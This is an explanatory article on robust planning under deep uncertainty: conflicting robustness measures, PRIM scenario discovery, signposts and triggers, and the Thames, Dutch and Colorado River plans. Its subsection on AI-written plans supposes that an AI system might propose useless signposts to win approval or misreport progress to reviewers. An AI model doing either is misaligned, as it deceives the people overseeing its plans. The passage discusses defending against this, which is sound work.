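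### How often the measures disagree about real plans

A table of four futures can exaggerate the problem, since anyone can choose numbers that make the rules conflict. McPhail and colleagues examined how often ten measures gave conflicting results for plans from three planning studies. In the first, they scored 72 combinations of desalination plants, stormwater schemes and rainwater tanks for southern Adelaide, Australia, by the share of years in which water supply met demand in each of 125 futures. In the second, they compared 19 rules for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy in 28 climate futures, scoring flood protection and irrigation separately. The third study tested 11 flood plans in 3,000 futures for an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine delta.

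For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two plans in the same order. Measures that ranked plans at random would agree about half the time. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Measures | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Rhine model: damage | Rhine model: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and Laplace | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
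| Wald and Savage | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Wald and Laplace | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Savage and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |
| Laplace and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

The rules of Savage and Laplace, which led to different plans in the city's case, agreed on at least 89 percent of the comparisons everywhere. Wald's rule usually agreed with both, except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so they tied under Wald's rule, even though some were much better than others in the remaining futures. The city's plans would also tie under Wald's rule if they all failed completely in the worst drought.

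The lowest figures in the table involve a different type of measure, which describes how results vary. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of the futures. "Peakedness" describes the shape of the distribution of results. A plan can be very consistent without being any good. Plan C would have no undesirable deviations, and neither would a plan that scored 1 in every future. At Lake Como, the ranking by undesirable deviations was almost the reverse of Savage's for irrigation, with 6 percent agreement. McPhail and colleagues attribute this to the uneven effect of declining snow on different operating rules. An analyst who wants steady results should therefore report how well a plan performs as well as how steady it is.

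Two of the co-authors had already studied Lake Como with the classical rules. They treated each rule as an attitude the lake's operator might have when balancing farmers' need for water against the risk of flooding the shore. Performance varied considerably between rules, and analysts who assumed the wrong attitude generally underestimated how well the system would do. The measure of robustness was therefore one of the uncertainties in their forecast of the operator's decisions.

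The disagreements were larger in North Carolina. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman, Reed and colleagues studied the Research Triangle, where neighbouring water utilities can restrict use in a drought, buy water from one another and insure against lost revenue. They varied how they generated plans, sampled futures and measured robustness, and found that these choices led to substantially different plans. Bonham and colleagues later reported that the study's most robust plan by one regret measure was among the least robust by a satisficing measure.

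Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that the utilities had asked for reliability above 99 percent, restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below a 5 percent limit. Of the measures they compared, only a satisficing measure that combined all three requirements led to a plan that met them. This isn't very surprising, since no other measure contained the requirements. But it shows the drawback of using a general-purpose measure when the parties know what they need, because the utilities would have received a plan that scored well on robustness but failed their own standards.

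Bonham and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, tested 463 possible rules for cutting water deliveries when Lake Mead, the largest reservoir on the river, runs low. They ran each rule in 500 futures. A rule passed in a given future if it met three requirements, which they scored separately: Lake Mead was below 1,000 feet above sea level no more than 10 percent of the time, Lake Powell was below 3,490 feet no more than 5 percent of the time, and the average shortage in the lower basin stayed under 600,000 acre-feet. The federal government's analysis of the river also uses this kind of satisficing.

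They kept the plans that no other plan dominated on the three satisficing scores, then dropped those that met either the Lake Mead or the shortage requirement in fewer than 70 percent of futures, which left fourteen. In their worst results, five of the fourteen had severe annual shortages, about a million acre-feet larger than those of the other nine. The requirements had covered the average shortage but not the largest shortage in a single year. An analyst who looked only at the satisficing scores could have recommended one of those five without knowing how large its shortages could get.

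Bonham and colleagues conclude that people should look at many measures before deciding which they care about. They cite a workshop in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of plan after seeing results for four objectives instead of two. McPhail and colleagues instead advise matching the measure to the decision. A satisficing measure suits a hard requirement, such as keeping a city from running out of water. Regret suits a utility that worries about paying for capacity it will not need. Where failure would be severe, they suggest giving more weight to the harshest futures.

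People who commit to a measure in advance may miss an outcome they would have hated, as the Lake Mead example shows, but those who choose it after seeing the results can pick whichever measure supports the plan they already wanted. The parties could set their requirements first, look at the other measures afterwards, and record why they changed anything. Bonham and colleagues' software logs each filter the user applies, which would let others see such changes.

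### The charge of excessive caution

Under Wald's rule the city rejects A, although A beats C by 60, 50 and 20 points in three futures and loses to it by 35 in one. Critics worry that robustness tests generally treat ambitious plans this way. An ambitious plan usually has more ways to go wrong than a modest one, so an analyst who searches for failures will find more of them, and the plan will be rejected even if its failures are few and its gains are large. McPhail and colleagues agree about Wald's rule, which they describe as highly averse to risk and say leads to very conservative solutions.

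The charge rests on the theory of expected utility. Suppose severe drought has probability *p* and the other three futures split the remaining probability equally. A city that maximised its expected score would choose A if *p* were below 44 percent, B if it were between 44 and 70 percent, and C only if it were above 70 percent. A city that chooses C therefore acts as though it were fairly sure of a severe drought. If its residents think the chance is about 10 percent, they are giving up an expected 35 points to avoid a 35-point loss that will probably never occur.

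Statisticians have proved versions of this for a wide class of problems, in which any choice that is not plainly wasteful maximises expected value under some set of probabilities. An advocate of expected utility can therefore ask the user of a robustness rule to state and defend those probabilities. The advocate can also ask whether the rule counts caution twice. In expected utility theory, the scores already reflect how people feel about gains and losses. If the city set A's score in a severe drought at 5 because running short of water would be terrible, a rule that then looks only at that score counts the same fear again.

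Water planners have traditionally followed a version of the expected-value approach, which *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) describes as investing until one more dollar spent on reducing risk saves just one dollar in expected losses. The paper objects that this may not keep the system working if the climate changes in ways the estimates did not allow for. Under deep uncertainty the parties also have no agreed probabilities, and the mathematical result does not supply them. It shows that a choice is consistent with some set of probabilities, which does not help two hydrologists who disagree about which probabilities to use.

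As with the reservoir and the recycling plant, the parties may need to agree only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. Hydrologists who put the chance of severe drought at 5 and 30 percent should both choose A if they accept the scores, so here a test for robustness supports the ambitious plan. The criticism that robust methods favour cautious plans applies more to ranking plans mechanically by their worst results than to robust decision making as RAND describes it, in which people make the final choice.

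Measuring regret also partly addresses the charge that robustness favours cautious plans, because regret counts the gains a plan forgoes. Plan C has the largest regret of the three, since in a wet climate the city would have earned 60 points more with A. In Robalino and Lempert's study, regret favoured the more active policy, which added a subsidy to the tax. But Savage's rule can still be too cautious for someone who cares about expected value. Under that rule, the city would choose B, which averages almost nine points less than A, to reduce the largest regret from 35 to 30, and few people would accept that trade.

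Planners may also be able to carry out an ambitious plan in stages and change course before most of the losses occur. If a staged version of A scored 95, 85, 55 and 30, it would do at least as well as B in every future, so the city would have no reason to choose B.

The cautious plan sometimes involves doing more. In *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty*, Estevez, Feke and colleagues (2026) modelled how stretches of coast around the world would adapt to rising seas, and compared choices that minimise cost with choices that minimise regret, which they measured in cost. Where the regret rule changed the strategy, it usually led to more adaptation, mainly through retreat from land up to a higher elevation. Total adaptation costs were about the same as under the cost-minimising rule, but flood damage was 3 to 50 percent lower.

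This is good evidence against the idea that robust choices mean doing little. If a community retreats from too little land and the sea rises quickly, the floods can cost far more than it saved, so minimising regret favours action. It is weaker evidence against the original charge that robustness favours cautious plans. Moving farther from the shore protects a community against a loss, while the critics are mainly concerned about plans that offer a large gain but might fail. The results also come from a model in which communities adapt immediately. Real communities often delay, which might change both the costs and the damage avoided. Estevez and colleagues also tested only a limited set of decision rules.

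The charge holds most clearly when analysts rank plans by their worst result, or by how often they meet a goal that a modest plan can easily meet. With a goal of 35, C passes in every future, so a report listing only failures would omit the 60 points it forgoes in a wet climate. The charge is also strong when decision makers can withstand failures and face the same decision many times. If a government backed 100 projects with scores like A's, each with an independent 10 percent chance of the bad outcome, about ten would fail, but the average would still be about 75 points per project, against 40 for projects like C.

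A city usually builds its water system once, and a severe drought tends to affect its neighbours too, so it cannot rely on averaging in the same way. If a bad result would leave people without water, or could not be reversed, it may be sensible to give up some expected gain to avoid it, even if it is unlikely. The parties can decide how much gain to give up only if the analysts report what each plan would achieve where it succeeds as well as where it fails.

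## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Knowing that a plan failed in 200 of 1,000 futures is of little use to a town council, because the figure is not a probability and 200 database rows are too many to take in. In scenario discovery, an algorithm searches the database for a short description of the failures, such as "demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and river inflow is below 90 percent of normal". The futures that fit the description make up a scenario. A hydrologist can judge whether the description makes physical sense, and anyone with the simulator can check it by running new futures on either side of the two limits.

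RAND developed the technique in the early 2000s as an alternative to traditional scenario planning, in which people write the scenarios before they know how the plan performs.

### Peeling away the successes

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 as a general way to find the parts of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. In scenario discovery, that quantity is the share of cases in which the plan fails.

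Suppose a water utility tests a plan in 1,000 futures. Demand growth ranges from 0 to 5 percent a year, inflow from 75 to 125 percent of normal, and construction overruns from 0 to 80 percent. PRIM starts with a "box" containing all 1,000 futures. The plan fails in 200 of them, or 20 percent. PRIM then tests cutting a slice, often 5 percent of the futures, from either end of each factor's range, which gives six possible cuts. If the 50 futures with the highest inflow include no failures, removing them leaves 200 failures among 950 futures, or 21.1 percent. If the 50 with the slowest demand growth include two failures, removing them leaves 20.8 percent. In the basic version, PRIM makes whichever cut raises the share of failures most, then tests six new cuts on what remains.

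PRIM would need about 33 cuts to shrink this box to 180 futures. An algorithm that removed 30 percent at a time would need only about five, but one badly placed cut could discard many failures. PRIM is called "patient" because its cuts are small. It stops when the box reaches a minimum size, then tries adding slices back in case it has cut too far. The analyst then picks one box from the sequence.

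The chosen box may include restrictions that add little. Suppose it contains the futures with growth above 2 percent, inflow below 90 percent and overruns above 4 percent, and that 146 of these 171 futures are failures. Without the limit on overruns, the box would contain 180 futures, including 150 failures. The share of failures would fall only from 85 to 83 percent, so the analyst would probably drop that limit to simplify the description.

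### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts judge a box by three criteria. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. If *F* is the set of failures and *B* the set of futures in the box, then

coverage = |*F* ∩ *B*| / |*F*| and density = |*F* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|.

The utility's two-factor box has a coverage of 150/200, or 75 percent, and a density of 150/180, or 83 percent. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of course slides, compares coverage to recall and density to precision in machine learning. The table shows how both scores might change as the box shrinks.

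| Description | Futures in box | Failures in box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Inflow below 90% | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| Inflow below 90%, growth above 2% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Inflow below 85%, growth above 3% | 80 | 78 | 39% | 98% |

A utility that would start an expensive emergency programme whenever the conditions appeared might prefer the smallest box, because its high density means fewer false alarms, while a utility that must not miss a failure might prefer to watch inflow alone.

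The third criterion, interpretability, is how easily people can understand and use the description. It has no agreed formula, so analysts usually count the boxes and the factors that each box restricts. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with two or three factors. These counts are only a proxy. Finding out whether people draw the right conclusions from such descriptions requires experiments like those in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015).

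### Curved boundaries and classification trees

The utility runs short when demand exceeds supply, so on a graph of growth against inflow, the line between success and failure may well be diagonal or curved. The sides of a PRIM box are always parallel to the axes, so the box will include some successes in its corners and leave out some failures.

Classification trees are the main alternative. The algorithm splits the futures in two at some value of one factor, choosing the split that best separates successes from failures. It then repeats this on each part. A tree for the utility might find that the plan fails if inflow is below 90 percent and growth is above 2 percent, or if growth is above 4.5 percent whatever the inflow. Trees can approximate an irregular region with several boxes, but each box makes the description longer. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees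 often score better than PRIM on coverage and density but need too many boxes to be useful for policy.

To compare the methods, ter Horst and colleagues replaced the simulator with shapes they drew themselves, so they knew exactly where the failures lay. They scattered 10,000 points over each shape and blurred its edges, since real simulators rarely produce a sharp boundary. They also tried an oblique tree, which can make slanted cuts.

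| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | Classification tree | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Oblique tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | Classification tree | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Oblique tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

Neither tree was clearly more accurate than PRIM, and their results were usually harder to explain. The oblique tree found a single region for the barbell, but describing it took four inequalities, each combining both factors. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the method of choice. Their evidence is limited to two shapes with two factors each, and they picked the PRIM boxes by hand from a range of possible trade-offs.

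Analysts can also rotate the data before running PRIM, so that a slanted boundary lines up with the sides of the box. This works only if the whole boundary slants the same way, and it produces conditions on weighted sums of growth and inflow, which few council members could interpret. Where possible, it seems better to give the algorithm a combined factor that people already use, such as the ratio of demand to supply.

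Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2024), in *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, compare a wider range of methods by interpretability, flexibility and accuracy. In an earlier version of the taxonomy, in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023), PRIM is the least flexible and generally the easiest to interpret, followed by classification trees, logistic regression and ensembles of many models. Logistic regression replaces the box with a smooth estimate of the chance of failure,

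*P*(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂)),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are factors such as growth and inflow, and the computer fits the *b* values to the runs. It can follow a diagonal boundary, and it distinguishes a future near the boundary from one far inside, whereas PRIM treats every future in the box alike.

A more flexible method may also fit chance patterns in the data. Bonham fitted two methods to 80 percent of a set of simulated futures and tested them on the rest. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly classified all the futures it was fitted to, but only 72 percent of the new ones. Logistic regression correctly classified 78 percent of the futures it was fitted to and 73 percent of the new ones. The example favoured logistic regression because Bonham had built it around a linear relationship, but it shows why analysts should test a description on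 futures that the algorithm has not used.

### The 25 percent renewable energy goal

Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking inside the box* (2010) applied scenario discovery to campaigners' proposal that the United States get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. RAND had found that this would require dramatic technical progress unless consumers paid significantly more, according to FMLink's *RAND study says major tech progress needed for 25 percent renewable energy* (2008). Much depended on whether farmers and foresters could supply large amounts of cheap biomass that was easy to convert into energy.

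Bryant and Lempert ran the policy through 882 futures and counted the costliest 10 percent as failures. Bryant later shared the data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses it as a worked example with nine uncertain factors. Bryant and Lempert's Scenario A was a box that restricted four factors, including the cost of producing biofuel. They also plotted coverage against density for boxes limited to one, two or three factors, to show how much accuracy each additional factor added.

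With a cutoff at the costliest 10 percent, about 88 of the 882 futures would count as failures even if the policy were affordable in all of them or ruinous in all of them. Scenario A therefore describes when the policy is unusually expensive, but someone still has to decide whether it is too expensive. A fixed limit on cost would avoid this problem, but people may disagree about where to set it.

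Analysts can repeat the search with several thresholds for success and see whether the same factors keep appearing. They can also model cost directly, without sorting futures into successes and failures, and let each party apply its own limit afterwards. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explores alternative sets of impact measures for droughts in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where water users differ in what they stand to lose.

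A factor can also enter the box by chance. PRIM tries many small cuts across nine factors, so it may find a slice with few failures even along a factor that has nothing to do with them. *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016) reproduces two checks from the renewable energy study. In one, Bryant and Lempert ran PRIM again on smaller samples of the 882 futures. Biofuel production cost appeared in 90 percent of the resulting boxes, while the factors left out of Scenario A each appeared in 40 percent or less.

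The other check was a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would make a restriction look as useful as it does. If the true failure rate were 83 percent, 171 futures would include at least 146 failures roughly one time in four, which is another reason to drop the utility's limit on overruns. In the renewable energy study, three of the four factors passed easily, but the estimate for biofuel cost was 0.19, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

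The two checks therefore give different results for biofuel cost. The significance test may be more reliable, because samples drawn from the same 882 futures can repeat the same coincidence. But it is too lenient, since PRIM has searched through many cuts for the ones that look best. New futures would be a fairer test of whether biofuel cost belongs in the box. Analysts can also use adaptive sampling, adding runs where the existing ones leave the most doubt, often near the edge of the box.

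### Failures outside the box

A memorable description of the danger may lead council members to assume wrongly that the plan is safe in all other conditions. In the utility's case, 50 of the 200 failures lie outside the box, or about 6 percent of the 820 futures there. Thirty of them occur when inflow is at least 90 percent of normal. Some of the 50 may also be worse than any failure inside the box, which the box's scores would not show.

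Analysts usually respond by removing the futures in the first box and running PRIM again on the rest. This may reveal a separate cause, such as a long drought in a period of otherwise normal inflow. But some failures may be too scattered to form a second box. In the barbell test, PRIM found the two round ends but no acceptable box for the bar between them, which is partly why its coverage was only 68 percent. Analysts can at least report how many failures fall outside the boxes and describe the worst ones individually.

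### Why a failure condition needs no forecast

Analysts can report that a plan usually fails when growth exceeds 2 percent and inflow is below 90 percent without estimating how likely those conditions are. They learn this by comparing simulated futures in which the conditions hold with others in which they do not. Doubling the number of dry futures in the ensemble would raise the overall share of failures, but these thresholds should stay roughly the same. Coverage and density could change, however, because both depend on how the analysts spread the futures. The analysts also judge plausibility when they decide how far each range should extend.

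People can bring in their own views of likelihood afterwards. If someone gives the conditions in the box a probability *p*, and the failure rates inside and outside it are the same as in the ensemble, the plan's chance of failure is

0.83*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*).

The chance of failure is about 14 percent if *p* is 10 percent, and about 45 percent if *p* is 50 percent. If the council would pay for a backup supply when the chance of failure is above 25 percent, it should buy one if *p* is more than about 24 percent. Analysts later mapped such thresholds for the Colorado River, showing which beliefs about the future would favour keeping the existing rules.

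The comparison can be simpler when two plans fail under similar conditions. Bonham gives a hypothetical example in which a river's existing rules fail if inflow drops below 95 percent of the historical average, while the same rules with added desalination plants fail only below 90 percent. The plants prevent failure only when inflow is between 90 and 95 percent of the average, so the parties can concentrate on whether that is likely enough to justify the cost.

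## Monitoring a plan's assumptions while it is carried out

A council may know that its plan will probably fail if demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and inflow is below 90 percent of normal. It can adopt the plan without first predicting whether this will happen, measure growth and inflow every year, and change the plan if they approach these limits. This works only if the measurements give enough warning for the council to make the change.

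### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning, which RAND devised for the US Army, is a procedure for monitoring a plan's assumptions that doesn't require a simulator. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. They call the assumptions that Dewar's 2002 book of the same title terms "load-bearing" "important".

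Planners list the plan's assumptions and identify those that the plan depends on heavily and that a plausible event could overturn within the plan's lifetime. They then look for shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption from failing, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. If a failure would be welcome, a shaping action can also help bring it about. Planners also choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that indicate an assumption is becoming more or less secure.

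The RAND team tried this on AirLand Battle-Future, the Army's draft concept of September 1990 for how it would fight over the next 15 years. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who wrote them, and agreed with those officers on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these, and the team had to infer the other eight from the choices in the plan. For example, an army that decides to stress offensive operations presumably believes something about its enemies that makes attacking worthwhile. A promise to train excellent soldiers is less informative, because any army would make it.

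The concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army could operate in much the same way if it fought alone. An unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the concept would be in serious trouble if they were not. Among the examples that Dewar and colleagues printed, only the unstated assumptions were arguably load-bearing. A reviewer who checks only a planner's listed assumptions may therefore miss the most important ones.

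To find out what might overturn the assumptions, the team asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and then had to work out what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, which suggested how the assumption about long-range weapons might fail.

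The signposts for that failure were fairly clear. A foreign power would probably demonstrate a technology for defeating precision weapons or stealth some years before its forces could use it, and the usual length of that delay was roughly known. The Army could have responded with a shaping action, such as research on countermeasures, and hedged by training some units to fight without long-range weapons.

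Another assumption, that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining global stability, was much harder to monitor. The United Nations might take over that role, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would be ambiguous evidence of such a change. Workshop participants tried hard to find a single event that would settle the question and could not. In such cases planners have to judge how much evidence, taken together, should count as a warning.

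Dewar and colleagues also describe a success at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The investment depended on high gas prices, which might fall if Western Europe dropped an informal limit on Soviet supplies. Shell's planners named several people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The story comes from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz, and it would be stronger evidence if it also included the signposts that Shell watched without result.

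### Tipping points and triggers

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes a way to arrange a series of actions when each will be adequate only for a time. Analysts work out each action's adaptation tipping point, which is the amount of change beyond which it no longer meets its goal. At IJmuiden in the Netherlands, for example, sluices drain water into the sea at low tide, but pumps will have to drain all of it once the sea has risen by about 0.4 metres. At the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the country's largest lake, the same will happen after a rise of 0.8 to 1.0 metres.

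The analysts then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each line represents an action and ends at that action's tipping point, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another action. Planners can see from the map which early choices would rule out later ones. For example, a town that builds houses against its dike may have no room to widen the dike later.

A tipping point expressed as a sea level has no date. People who disagree about how fast the sea is rising can still agree that a wall will fail at 0.50 metres. But the town needs to start on the replacement before then, and to decide when, it has to make an assumption about speed. If *S* is the rise at which the old defence fails, *r* is the yearly rise and *L* is the number of years needed to build the next defence, the trigger is

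*T* = *S* − *rL*.

Suppose a town's sea defence meets its goal until the sea has risen 0.5 metres, and a new barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 0.12 metres during construction, so the town has to start building when the rise reaches 0.38 metres. If the rate doubles just after that, the sea will reach the limit in 7.5 years, and the town will spend the remaining 7.5 years of construction behind a defence that no longer meets its goal.

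The town can protect itself by setting the trigger for a faster rise, but it may then build too early.

| Rate used to set the trigger | Trigger | Years left if the sea rises 8 mm a year | Years left if it rises 16 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | 0.38 m | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12 mm a year | 0.32 m | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| 16 mm a year | 0.26 m | 30 | 15 |

With a trigger of 0.26 metres, the barrier would be ready in time at either rate, but at the slower rate it would be finished 15 years before the town needed it. Splitting the work into stages shortens that gap. If design and land purchase take seven of the project's 15 years, the town can begin those at 0.26 metres and wait until about 0.37 metres to start building. The barrier would still be ready in time at the faster rate, and at the slower rate it would be only eight years early.

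### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency published a plan of this kind for London and the Thames estuary in 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, closes when a forecast tide would overtop the walls upstream. Closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency aims to keep them to an average of no more than 50 a year. Raising the upstream walls would reduce closures, and the original plan was to do this by 2065 and upgrade or replace the barrier by 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency moves the dates but keeps the planned wall heights.

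The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, which it reviewed in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Closures of the Thames Barrier are the most direct sign that the limit of 50 a year is approaching, but they vary greatly with the weather and the tides. There were 50 in the year from mid-2013, 24 and 20 in two earlier years, and no more than ten in any other year up to mid-2020. Treating a single year with 50 closures as the trigger would have caused a false alarm. The agency found no statistically significant increase in closures, although the sea had been rising throughout.

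The count also depends on how the agency uses the barrier. It sometimes closes the gates to reduce river flooding in west London, a practice it planned to phase out by 2035. Ending it would lower the number of closures without any change in the sea.

River flows were also hard to interpret. Over 30 years, 93 percent of the flows the agency analysed had increased, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variability. Rare floods are even worse signposts. If a flood with a 1 percent annual chance becomes twice as likely, the chance of seeing none in 20 years falls only from 82 to 67 percent, so a planner waiting for one will probably see none in either case.

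Sea level showed a clearer change. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At the recent rate, the sea would rise another 10 centimetres in about 28 years, compared with about 71 years at the longer-term average. The agency warned that the rise might not follow its projections, because changes in global emissions or the Antarctic ice sheet could alter it significantly.

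In 2023 the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2021 review had already suggested that the walls might be needed sooner, because the agency was using higher figures for projected sea level rise and present-day spring tides. New projections and better estimates therefore seem to have moved the walls' deadline more than any trend in barrier closures did. The agency still relies on forecasts to decide when to adapt the plan.

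The dates may have to change again. On August 6, 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of the plan's 15-year monitoring review to its online collection *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because the gates were closing more often than anticipated. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the newspaper also reported that closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

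These figures show how much depends on *L*. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets deadlines of 2040 for choosing an option and 2070 for having it in place, which leaves 30 years between them. If London needs the new barrier between 2050 and 2060 and construction takes 30 years, work would have to begin between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the deadline for the decision. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

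### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme covers flood protection, freshwater supply and land-use adaptation across the Netherlands. Its staff check every six years whether it is still on the right course. In the latest check, reported in the plan for 2027, they concluded that all three parts need more effort (Deltaprogramma, 2026). They also want the country to prepare in good time for its storm surge barriers to reach the end of their working lives in the second half of the century, and to reserve space along major waters for stronger dikes.

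The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the results to the cabinet in September 2026, after a summer of drought. *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (Deltaprogramma, 2026) cites that summer's freshwater shortages and advancing salt water as further evidence of the country's vulnerability. One dry summer is weak evidence of a trend, but better evidence that the present system cannot cope with a summer like that, whatever caused it. Verdaas said water spending should rise from about 1 percent of national income, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 percent, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*.

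The Dutch have also had trouble carrying out measures they had already decided on. The national audit office found that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from the programme's first phase (2015–2021) had fallen behind schedule. In *Zorgen over zoetwater* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the office concluded that delays were increasing the cost of the measures while damage accumulated, and that the responsible minister was giving too little direction.

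Planners can allow for those delays when they set a trigger, though better monitoring would not have prevented them. If the barrier in the earlier example is likely to take 20 years rather than 15, the town should start at 0.34 metres instead of 0.38.

### Signposts for plans written by AI systems

People reviewing a plan written by an AI system may be unable to foresee its effects and may have little reason to trust the system's own forecast. They can require a list of the assumptions the plan depends on, with an early, observable sign that each is failing. Suppose an AI system advises a city to pay residents to replace their lawns instead of building a reservoir, and the plan works only if 20 percent of residents accept within five years. The reviewers could require the city to start designing the reservoir if fewer than 6 percent have accepted after two years. The city can count how many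 residents have accepted without understanding how the system arrived at its advice.

If there is a simulator, the reviewers can test the signpost before anyone adopts the plan. Analysts check the stored runs to see whether and when the number of applications would have fallen below the threshold. Suppose the plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The signpost gives at least five years' warning in 150 of them and no warning in the other 50. It also gives a false warning in 80 of the 800 futures in which the plan succeeds. It misses a quarter of the failures, and about a third of its warnings are false. These shares depend on how the analysts sampled the futures, but the reviewers can use them to compare signposts.

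This test also offers some protection against a planner who picks useless signposts. A system trained to get its plans approved might propose a threshold that no plausible future would reach, or a measurement that changes only after the damage is done. The test would expose either one, because the signpost would give no useful warning in the futures where the plan fails. The test would not reveal assumptions that the planner left out and the simulator does not represent. Reviewers would have to search for those themselves, as the RAND team did with the Army's concept.

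Dewar and colleagues warned that someone can deliberately make a signpost misleading, such as a military opponent who sends false messages. They had outsiders in mind, but an AI system that both writes a plan and reports on its progress could mislead reviewers in the same way. It is safer if people choose the signposts and collect the measurements themselves.

Some harms give no early sign. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, anti-tank weapons came as a surprise, and Dewar and colleagues took this as a reason to hedge immediately instead of waiting for a signal. Likewise, if a fault in a city's flood-control software would appear only in the first severe storm, years of normal readings would be little evidence that the software worked, so the city would need a backup from the start.

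A signpost is also useless if nobody can act on it. A city that sells its water rights to pay for the lawn programme may learn within two years that the programme is failing and still have no way to get the water back. Reviewers can ask the city to try the payments first and sell the rights only after enough residents have accepted. If the irreversible step has to come first, they must use the evidence available before the plan begins to decide whether to accept it.

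## Use in river, coastal and infrastructure planning

On August 21, 2026, US Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum signed a ten-year framework for running Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two largest reservoirs on the Colorado River. The river serves about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. Federal analysts had tested a version of the framework and several rival plans in 400 simulated futures. RAND had brought its methods to the basin 14 years before the signing, so we can compare what the tests found with how the government responded.

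### Why the 2007 rules failed

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided the basin into an upper and a lower half and gave each 7.5 million acre-feet a year. Its negotiators relied on an average inflow of 18 million, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*. From 2016 to 2025, the natural flow at Lees Ferry, a gauge just below Lake Powell, averaged 12.1 million. Natural flow is an estimate of how much water would pass the gauge if nobody upstream used any. The river is shrinking partly because of overallocation and partly because climate change is reducing snowpack and increasing evaporation, as Gardner reported in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (2026).

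Lake Powell collects water from the upper basin and releases it through Glen Canyon Dam. The water then runs through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. Holding more water in one lake leaves less in the other. If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet above sea level, the dam can no longer generate electricity, and all releases have to go through a set of outlets that engineers are wary of using alone for long periods.

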